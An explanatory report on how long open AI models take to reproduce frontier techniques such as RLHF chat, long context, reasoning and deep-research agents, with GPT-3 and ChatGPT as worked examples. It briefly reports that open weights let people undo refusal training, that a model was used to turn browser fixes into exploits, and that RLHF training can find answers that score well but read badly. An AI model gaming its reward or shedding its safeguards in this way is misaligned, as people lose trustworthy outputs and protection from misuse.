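# Measured intervals between the frontier introduction of AI techniques and their open reproduction

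## The seven techniques and the degrees of openness

Leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind introduce new techniques in systems that run on their own servers, and other developers later publish versions that anyone can download. The delay varies widely. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI announced deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds, in *Introducing deep research* (2025). Two days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a similar open agent and an account of how its team built it, *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, about 16 months after the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose performance it matched. The 16-month figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, as reported by TIME in November 2024.

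The two teams copied very different things, though people call both events reproduction. Hugging Face's team wrote software to steer OpenAI's own o1 model, as Hugging Face said when it announced the agent, while Meta trained a complete model of its own.

The frontier introduction of a technique is its first public release or announcement in a leading developer's system. The interval runs from that date to the first open artefact (a downloadable model, program or dataset) that passes a stated test of reproduction. Its length depends on whether the test requires only a working version, a score equal to the original's, a published recipe or a successful rerun by a second group.

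### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. For models of GPT-4's generation, this stage used most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question.

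Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Post-training can change a model substantially without any new pretraining. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model had the same base as its predecessor and that "every gain comes from post-training". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) singles out that sentence as the technically important one. This is Z.ai's own account, but it shows why the distinction matters for copying, since a team that can download a good base model can attempt a post-training technique without paying for pretraining.

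A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it (prompts, tools, memory and a control loop) that turns the text into action. For example, when the model outputs a search request, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. Hugging Face compared several leading models with and without a simple scaffold and found gains of up to 60 points. Building a scaffold requires no training. It does not require access to the model's weights either, because the scaffold can call a closed model over the internet.

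### What each technique does

**Chat models tuned with human feedback** answer a request, whereas a base model would continue its text. OpenAI brought the technique to a wide public with ChatGPT in November 2022. The tuning is part of post-training. People compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers that the second model rates highly.

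**Image input** lets a user include a photograph, chart or screenshot in a prompt and ask about it. Developers usually attach an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into the same kind of numerical vectors that the language model uses for words, and train the combination on images paired with text. This changes the model itself, and developers can do it during pretraining or to a finished language model. Many capable models lack image input. In its launch results for deep research, OpenAI marked its own o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as not multimodal and gave their scores on text-only questions.

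**Long context windows** let a user put a whole book or several long documents into one prompt. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced that Anthropic had expanded the window of its Claude models from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words. As a demonstration, the company changed one line of *The Great Gatsby*, and Claude Instant found it in 22 seconds. The limit depends on the network's design and the length of its training texts, so the technique belongs mainly to pretraining, but developers can also extend a finished model's window with a shorter round of further training.

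**Function calling** connects a model to other software. OpenAI introduced it in June 2023 with *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), and the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) described the loop the same day. A developer sends the model a description of the available functions in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. If a function would help, the model returns a JSON request that names it. The developer's own code, a thin scaffold around the model, runs the function and passes the result back. Post-training teaches the model to make well-formed requests at the right moment.

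**Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning** produces models that write out long reasoning before they answer and often catch and correct their own mistakes. The developer sets problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewards attempts that reach the right one, so nobody has to write example solutions for the model to imitate. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. The technique is applied entirely in post-training.

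**Computer use** means that an agent works through the same screen as a person, so it can use programs that have no interface for other software. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at a given position, and the scaffold performs it and takes the next screenshot. Anthropic introduced a test version in October 2024. All three layers contribute, since the model needs image input, post-training on screens and buttons, and a scaffold that can move the mouse.

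**Deep-research agents** take a question, search and read for some time (5 to 30 minutes in OpenAI's version), and return a report with citations. The technique is best understood as a specially trained model combined with a scaffold, so a team that rebuilds only the scaffold has copied only part of it. OpenAI emphasizes post-training, saying it trained the model with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, using the methods behind o1. Hugging Face described OpenAI's product as a language model plus an internal "agentic framework", or scaffold, and set out to rebuild the framework. OpenAI's account is stronger evidence because OpenAI knows what it did, while Hugging Face was inferring from outside.

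### Degrees of openness

Developers can publish any of the pieces described above and withhold the others, which leaves several degrees between closed and open.

| Degree | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API access only | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights, restricted licence | The weights, with limits on their use | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
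| Open weights, free licence | The weights, for almost any purpose | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
| Open code | Program code, with or without a model | Hugging Face's deep-research agent |
| Open data | The training data | Stable Diffusion 2 (Stability AI) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | OLMo (Ai2) |

An API, or application programming interface, lets customers' programs send requests to a model without giving customers a copy of it. The developer can monitor how they use the model, change it or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the user has the file. Anyone can download it, but running it may take far more memory than a home computer has. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, occupy about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

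Licences matter less in practice than on paper. Llama users must accept a policy that forbids military use, but TIME pointed out that Meta can hardly enforce it once people have the weights. Reuters had just reported that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence with no such restrictions. Openness can also vary between releases from the same company. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, under unrestricted open weights, and GPT-5, released two days later, under API access.

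Open code does not always come with an open model. Hugging Face published the code of its deep-research agent on GitHub, The Decoder reported, but the agent relied on o1, a closed model accessed through OpenAI's API. Far more often, developers release a model's weights but not the code and data used to train it, as Meta does with Llama. Open training data lets outsiders check it for problems. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told TIME that researchers and critics could search the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 for bias and copyright infringement, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for DALL-E.

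Only a fully open model lets outsiders repeat all of the work. The best-known fully open language model is OLMo, first released in February 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 has since turned to agents with *DR Tulu* (2025), which it presents as an open, end-to-end training recipe for deep research.

The usual reference point is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. The Initiative has long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software. Under the AI definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

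The Open Source Initiative's definition requires "data information", which lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share if it describes that data in full and lists the public and purchasable sources. TIME reported that companies would have to share the training data itself, an understandable mistake because the Initiative elsewhere summarises the requirement as "all necessary code, data and parameters". According to reasoning published by All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, European copyright exceptions permit training on protected works but not redistributing them, and a strict rule would also exclude models trained on private medical records. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open, and another group trying to repeat the training might not have the same data.

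OSPO Alliance (2025) presented criticisms of the definition from both sides. Some critics find it too strict, because developers have made thousands of modified versions of Llama without seeing Meta's training code, and because none of the leading commercial releases qualifies. Free-software advocates worry that it is too lenient. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy said that he did not yet know whether respect for users' rights requires publicly available training sets. Meta told TIME that no single definition exists. Usage remains loose. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls DeepSeek "fully open" because of its licence, but DeepSeek has not released its training data, so its models are open-weight by the stricter standard in the table.

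### Why anyone measures the intervals

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to keep techniques private, because they make money by selling access to their models and a technique is worth more to them while customers can get it nowhere else. Once an open version exists, any hosting company can offer it, and the price tends to fall. The UK's AI Security Institute found price differences when it tested models on simulated cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the same number of tokens, but the cheapest model got less far into the attack.

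A company's position in this market affects what it gives away. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta released models openly because selling access to them was not its business. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, under API access.

Governments are concerned about misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and tighten safeguards when it discovers misuse. It can do none of this for copies that people run privately, and it cannot recall them. AISI adds that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training, the part of post-training that makes a model decline harmful requests. The interval therefore gives defenders time to use the closed system to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same capability without supervision.

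A recent case shows what may then become available. Browser makers often publish the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A long interval also delays the benefits of open weights. According to AISI, open weights let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw, and they let safety researchers examine the weights directly. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that regulators can concentrate on a few closed developers if the gap widens, but will face open releases with no central body to regulate if it narrows.

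Most existing measurements, including those published by Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI (AISI's counterpart at the US standards agency NIST), measure how far whole models are behind the frontier. But a model's lag can vary by capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber tasks. A model's overall lag is therefore a poor guide for, say, a bank that wants to know when fraudsters will have an agent that can operate a computer. The bank needs a date for that particular technique.

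## Choosing a start date, an end date and a test of reproduction

To measure how long an open version of a technique took to appear, an analyst has to decide when the technique arrived and when an open version reproduced it. Both dates are open to argument, because companies often show a technique before customers can use it, and open developers may publish weights, code and data months apart. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and Ben Cottier traced its spread to other developers in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he wrote during a 2022 fellowship at Rethink Priorities. His findings support an interval of 7 months, 23 months or at least 29 months, depending on the question.

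### The interval as a formula

Let t be a technique and c a test of reproduction. Write s(t) for the start date of the technique and r(a) for the release date of an open artefact a. The interval is

I(t, c) = min r(a) − s(t)

where the minimum runs over every open artefact that performs t and passes c. For deep research, s(t) is 2 February 2025. If Hugging Face's agent of 4 February is the earliest open artefact that performs the function at all, the interval under the working-version test is two days.

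The formula takes a minimum, so finding an artefact that the analyst overlooked can only shorten the interval. A published interval is therefore an upper limit, and its accuracy depends on how thorough the search was. Cottier filtered a public database for language models whose training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. He then asked researchers whether they knew of others. One of them was a co-founder of EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3. By 1 September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3. He could not rule out secret government projects.

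The end date is also the date of release, even if the model's performance is measured later. If a laboratory publishes weights in May and outsiders discover in August that the model matches the original, the interval ends in May. If the test also requires the training data, and the laboratory publishes the data in September, the interval ends in September.

### Four tests of reproduction

The first open artefact that performs the function at all, however badly, passes the working-version test. This is the relevant test for concerns about uses that a poor copy could serve, and its date is usually the easiest to establish. It does not measure how well the copy works, so a weekend project counts the same as a serious rival to the original.

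To pass the score-match test, an open-weight model must equal the introducing system's launch score on a named benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. A pass means that outsiders have a model as good as the original on those tasks, though it may not be as good on others, since developers can tune a model towards a popular benchmark. The developer may also have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. If the model owes its score to a closed system's outputs, the pass is weak evidence that its developer could have reached that score without them.

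The open-recipe test concerns know-how. A developer passes it by publishing the training method, data and code, so that outsiders with enough money could repeat the work. A recipe may still leave out more than its author realises. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, on 992 graphics processors. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. When the training error suddenly grew, the team lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model. Few research papers record interventions like these. Meta also published its logbook, which gives other groups a much better chance of repeating the run than the architecture and data alone would.

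A recipe passes the independent-rerun test when a second group follows it and obtains the same result. This is the best evidence that the recipe is complete and that the original result was not luck. The blog post *Addendum* describes a careful attempt to replicate the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. It reported that the copy was identical in most technical details but performed significantly worse. OpenAI had not released the training text, which may or may not explain the difference. Reruns are rare because repeating a large training run is expensive and earns less credit than building something new, so the lack of a rerun is little evidence about whether a recipe works.

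The definitions fix the order of some intervals. Any open-weight model that matches the original's score also performs the function, so the score-match interval cannot be shorter than the working-version interval. Nobody can rerun a recipe before it is public, so the independent-rerun interval cannot be shorter than the open-recipe interval. The score match and the open recipe can come in either order, because a company may release weights that match the score but keep its data private, while a university group may publish a full recipe for a much weaker model.

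### Start dates

The candidates for the start date s(t) are the research paper, the announcement, the first access through an API, and general access. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020, opened an API to approved applicants in June, and removed the waiting list in November 2021. Meta released OPT-175B in early May 2022, 23 months after the paper but less than six months after the waiting list ended.

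Each date suits a different purpose. The paper date is best for studying how fast rivals learn, because the paper may contain the method. An announcement can help rivals even without the method, by showing that something works. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 but had not realized it would be so useful. The date of API access matters to developers who want to build products on a technique, and the date of general access matters to everyone else.

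The start date s(t) for each of the seven techniques is the first day any member of the public could use the technique in a leading developer's system, through a product or an API, free or paid. Invitation-only tests do not count. Where an earlier paper or announcement would change the result, the report also gives the interval measured from that earlier date. The announcement and the release usually fell on the same day, so choosing between them seldom matters. Image input is the main exception, because OpenAI demonstrated it months before ChatGPT users could try it.

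Outsiders can check the date a system became publicly available, and that date marks when customers could choose between the closed system and an open one. But it hides the time a company had the technique in private. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the paper on its large model Gopher by about nine months. He thought both companies delayed partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. An interval measured from public dates therefore understates a leader's head start over open developers, sometimes by most of a year.

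### End dates

By the same principle, the end date is the day on which anyone could obtain the artefact, which may be later than the announcement. When Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, a Chinese and English language model, in August 2022, it said that the weights were publicly available. In October, Cottier found that users still had to fill in an application form. Meta released versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the weights of the largest, with 175 billion, only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who requested them. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible, with a 90% range of 200 to 3,000.

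Access by approval, as with OPT-175B, is more open than an API but less open than open weights. Researchers who get the weights can study them freely, but a small company that wants to build a product cannot count on getting them. OPT-175B is therefore not an open-weight model, and an interval that ends with its release needs a note saying so.

### Negative and censored intervals

The formula gives a negative number when an open artefact passed the test before the start date. The result can depend on how the analyst describes the technique. OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019. If GPT-3's technique is writing fluent text from a prompt, GPT-2 could already do it, and the working-version interval is nearly minus seven months. If the technique is learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which the GPT-3 paper emphasised, GPT-2 is a much weaker candidate and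 the analyst has to keep searching among later models.

A negative interval does not show that the company copied the open version, because the two groups may have had the same idea independently or built on the same earlier paper. It is better to keep the minus sign than to replace the figure with zero, which would raise the average and hide the cases in which open developers led.

A censored interval arises when no open artefact has yet passed. There is then no minimum to take, and all that is known on the observation date T is that

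I(t, c) > T − s(t)

If a technique was introduced in January 2025 and had no open match by October 2026, the interval is only known to be at least 21 months. Statisticians have the same problem in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study.

Leaving out censored intervals, or treating them as if they had ended on the observation date, would make copying look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. The median, the middle value of a ranked list, often avoids this bias. Suppose five intervals are 2, 5 and 9 months, more than 12 months and more than 20 months. The median is 9 months, however long the last two turn out to be. But if the 12-month case had been running for only 4 months, it might end before or after 9 months, so the median would be uncertain.

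If a company introduced a technique three months ago, others have either reproduced it in under three months or not reproduced it yet, in which case its interval is censored. A list of only completed intervals will therefore make copying seem to have sped up, even if it hasn't.

### Changing benchmarks and closed components

The score-match test assumes that two scores are comparable, and often they are not. Organisers correct or replace benchmark questions, companies update models under the same name, and evaluators word their prompts differently. Zhang and colleagues followed the GPT-3 paper's prompts and set-up as closely as they could, but they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark, when they queried OpenAI's own model through the API. They suspected that the two teams had evaluated the task differently. They left MultiRC out of their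 averages, along with a second benchmark on which OPT always did better, because each seemed to favour one model systematically.

Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. One task in the OPT comparison has only 56 questions in the validation set used for scoring, so a single answer moves the score by 1.8 percentage points. A model that would get 80% right in the long run will commonly score five points above or below that on 56 questions. A fair comparison tests both models on the same version of the benchmark with the same tools, and uses a benchmark large enough to separate a real difference from chance. If the organisers have changed the benchmark since the introducing system launched, the original score is no longer comparable and that system needs to be retested on the new version.

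Some open programs call a closed model, as Hugging Face's deep-research agent called OpenAI's o1. It seems reasonable to count such an agent as a working version, as long as the dependence is stated, because anyone can run the code and get the function. The first agent that runs on an open-weight model then gets its own date. The later date is the important one for a bank worried about fraud, because OpenAI can ban a fraudster who uses o1. An agent that depends on a closed model cannot pass the score-match test, which requires an open-weight model.

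### GPT-3 as a worked example

Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, which nobody outside OpenAI could download, and asked how other developers obtained similar models. He distinguished four mechanisms of diffusion. In open publication, the original developer makes an artefact public or permits someone else to. In replication, another group trains its own copy. In incremental research, a group changes an existing method slightly and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two groups independently reach the same result. He set aside leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part so far.

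Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has an identical architecture to the original, was trained from random weights, and performs within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Starting from random weights rules out a modified copy of somebody else's model. The 2% limit, which he called somewhat arbitrary, excludes models that are much better as well as much worse. The architecture condition excludes even more. Using DeepMind's March 2022 research on how to divide computing power between model size and training text, Cottier calculated that a model with only about 15 billion parameters could equal GPT-3 at a third of the computing cost. Such a model would match GPT-3's scores but would not count as a replication, because its architecture would be different.

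His main results answer three separate questions.

| Question | Model | Time from GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| When did another developer produce a better model? | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months |
| When did an explicit replication succeed, with the weights available to outsiders? | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months |
| When could anyone download a clearly better model? | None by 15 November 2022 | At least 29 months (censored) |

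The 7-month figure runs to December 2020, the date DeepMind gave for Gopher's development. DeepMind's paper appeared a year later, so counting between public dates gives about 18 months. Gopher beat the best previous results, including GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those tested. But DeepMind never released the weights, so Gopher does not end an interval under the formula, which counts only open artefacts. The 7-month figure shows how quickly one well-funded closed laboratory caught up with another, and even that reading needs care because DeepMind had started to build larger language models before GPT-3 came out. A senior author on the Gopher paper said GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

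Work on OPT-175B took up only a small part of the 23 months before its release. Cottier estimated that the project took 78 days from its start to the finished model, which Meta had by January 2022. This implies that nearly a year and a half passed before the project began, and another few months between the end of training and the release. Much of a measured interval may therefore be time spent waiting for cheaper hardware or for a company to take an interest.

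| Cottier's estimates (90% range) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost with trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because Meta used newer graphics processors that could be up to six times as efficient. The total project costs are less certain than the costs of the final runs, because Cottier assumed, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, that trials and preliminary experiments bring a project's computing bill to between two and five times the cost of the final run. He warned that many of his figures could be off by as much as a factor of ten.

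The third question produces the censored interval, for which a study that closed in 2022 could give only a minimum length. Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022 no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately available for anyone to download. GLM-130B came close, beating GPT-3 by between one and nine points on the three evaluations its developers highlighted, but access to its weights still required approval. The interval had ended by July 2024 at the latest, when Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the much stronger GPT-4, was available.

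Slightly different conditions give different intervals. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research collaboration, came out in July 2022, and anyone with about 329 gigabytes of storage could download it. Cottier put its average score about two percentage points below GPT-3's, the same gap as for OPT-175B. If the test allows a two-point gap and requires unrestricted download, the interval is about 25 months. If the model must equal GPT-3's score, neither BLOOM nor OPT-175B passes.

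OPT-175B only just met the 2% limit. Zhang and colleagues judged that it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on 3, with erratic results on most of the rest. Readers of Cottier's study objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice. He accepted this and added a note in January 2023 that OPT-175B was very likely to be significantly less capable overall. He said that if he were starting again, he would probably not class it as a successful replication. If it was not one, nobody had replicated GPT-3 when his survey of models ended on 1 September 2022, and the 23 months become a second censored interval, of at least 27 months.

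## Chat models tuned with human feedback

After GPT-3, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train its models to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it trained the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI has indicated that it trained ChatGPT with the same procedure, though it has never published ChatGPT's training data.

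### How the tuning works

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts that came from OpenAI's API customers or that they wrote themselves. OpenAI then used about 13,000 of these prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

The contractors then ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair in which a person preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the training reduces the loss

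−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person would prefer y₁. Equal rewards give 50%, and a two-point lead for y₁ gives 88%.

The final stage needs no human labels. The supervised model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to raise the score. The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for people, however, and enough training will find answers that score well and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. The objective is to maximise the average of

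r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2.3 and the answer loses 2.3β points of reward. OpenAI added one more term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because tuning had otherwise lowered its scores on some public benchmarks.

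The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' preferences.

### InstructGPT or ChatGPT as the start

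InstructGPT reached OpenAI's API in January 2022, the paper followed in March, and ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. January is a strong candidate for the start date, because OpenAI had dropped the API's waiting list two months earlier and any developer could sign up. But it was not quite the beginning, because customers were already using earlier versions, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues gathered many of their prompts from those customers.

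ChatGPT is the better starting point for timing reproductions of a chat model. Anyone with a browser could talk to it, while InstructGPT was a component for software developers, and only 8.4% of the API prompts that OpenAI sorted by purpose were chat. Starting from InstructGPT would add ten months to every interval, and starting from the March paper would add nine. Either earlier start would make the shortest interval about four times as long but lengthen the two-year interval for an open recipe by less than half.

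| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from ChatGPT | Months from InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, by imitation | Alpaca (Stanford University) | March 2023 | 3 | 13 |
| Working version, with RLHF | StableVicuna (Stability AI) | April 2023 | 5 | 15 |
| Score match, AlpacaEval 2 (near tie) | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | July 2023 | 8 | 18 |
| Score match, Chatbot Arena votes | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | December 2023 | 12 | 22 |
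| Open recipe with a competitive model | Tülu 3 (Ai2) | November 2024 | 24 | 34 |
| Independent rerun of a chat recipe | None known | – | More than 46 | More than 56 |

If the technique were defined more loosely, as training models to follow instructions, the interval could be negative. Researchers had done this before InstructGPT with FLAN and T0, two 2021 collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. But when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 78% of comparisons with the FLAN version and 79% with the T0 version. The public tasks were mostly ones that a program can score, such as classification, whereas API customers mainly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

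### The first working versions

On 13 March 2023, a Stanford University team released Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the smallest of a family of base models from Meta, on 52,000 demonstrations for less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, they found that Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold through its API. The demonstrations were inputs and outputs of text-davinci-003, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. The team trained Alpaca to copy a model that had already been tuned using contractors, a reward model and reinforcement learning, and skipped those steps itself.

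Three more open chat models followed within seven weeks, and they differ in how much of OpenAI's method they used.

| Model | Source of its chat behaviour | Human-feedback reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Answers from text-davinci-003 | No |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | No |
| OpenAssistant | Conversations written by volunteers | No, supervised fine-tuning in the first models |
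| StableVicuna | Vicuna, then further training against a reward model | Yes |

OpenAssistant comes closest to OpenAI's first stage, because people wrote its examples. StableVicuna, from the end of April 2023, is the earliest of the four to include reinforcement learning, but it started from Vicuna and so was also trained indirectly on ChatGPT's answers. The working-version interval is three months if the technique is an assistant that answers requests, and five months if it is the training method.

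Alpaca's code and data were public, but it was built on LLaMA, which Meta had licensed for non-commercial use only and at first gave to researchers who applied. OpenAssistant avoided these restrictions with a version built on Pythia, a freely licensed model from EleutherAI. Counting only freely licensed models would put the working-version date in April.

### What the imitators copied

Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and such claims persuaded many people in the industry that closed companies would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The data were about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (a site where users post their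 ChatGPT exchanges), about 27,000 responses from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

About 70 paid raters then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Automatic ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends.

Results were very different on tests with fixed right answers, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia.

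| Model | Score, 7 billion parameters | Score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| After training on general ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

General imitation made the models worse at factual questions. It did not raise their scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) or HumanEval (short programming tasks), no matter how much data the team added, but a larger base model did.

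Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contrast to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors. The team had removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not check them reliably.

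The experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters and plain supervised training, and did not try reinforcement learning with ChatGPT as the judge. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT had seen the test questions in pretraining, which would inflate its scores. But the drop on Natural Questions is hard to attribute to any of these limits, because it is measured against the same model before tuning.

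This makes the working-version date harder to interpret. Alpaca and Vicuna do perform the function, since they answer requests in fluent prose where the base model drifted off topic. Three months is about the right interval for a use that depends on tone and fluency, such as writing spam, but it is far too short for a clinic that needs correct answers, and the clinic could not have learned this from the raters' approval. The targeted training also exposes a weakness in the score-match test. After training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of the 11 points between its base and ChatGPT, without any sign that it had become a better assistant in general.

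### Drawing level with GPT-3.5 Turbo

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without benchmark scores, so open models have no launch score to match. Most comparisons use GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT from March 2023, according to *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (2024).

Meta's Llama 2-Chat was the first serious attempt at an open reproduction. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) presented it in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike the imitators, it was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that its licence also permitted commercial use.

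*ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (Chen, Jiao et al., 2023), published a year after ChatGPT's release, collects the tasks on which an open model was claimed to equal or beat ChatGPT. It reports a widespread belief that open models such as Llama 2 lagged behind GPT-3.5, along with signs that the gap was closing fast. The selection favours open models because the paper set out to collect their successes. The scores below come from a January 2024 revision, which added Mixtral.

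| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.36 | 8.99 | 23.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.21 | 8.39 | 14.13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.42 | 8.30 | 18.26 |
| Yi-34B | 69.42 | – | 29.66 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | 6.86 | 13.87 |

Llama 2-Chat came within 0.3 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, effectively a tie, but was far behind on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns. AlpacaEval 2 is the less trustworthy of the two because it ranked Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, above GPT-4, which led by 16 points on the leaderboard of knowledge and reasoning tests. Both benchmarks use a strong model such as GPT-4 as the judge, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that GPT-4 tended to favour the same imitators as their human raters did.

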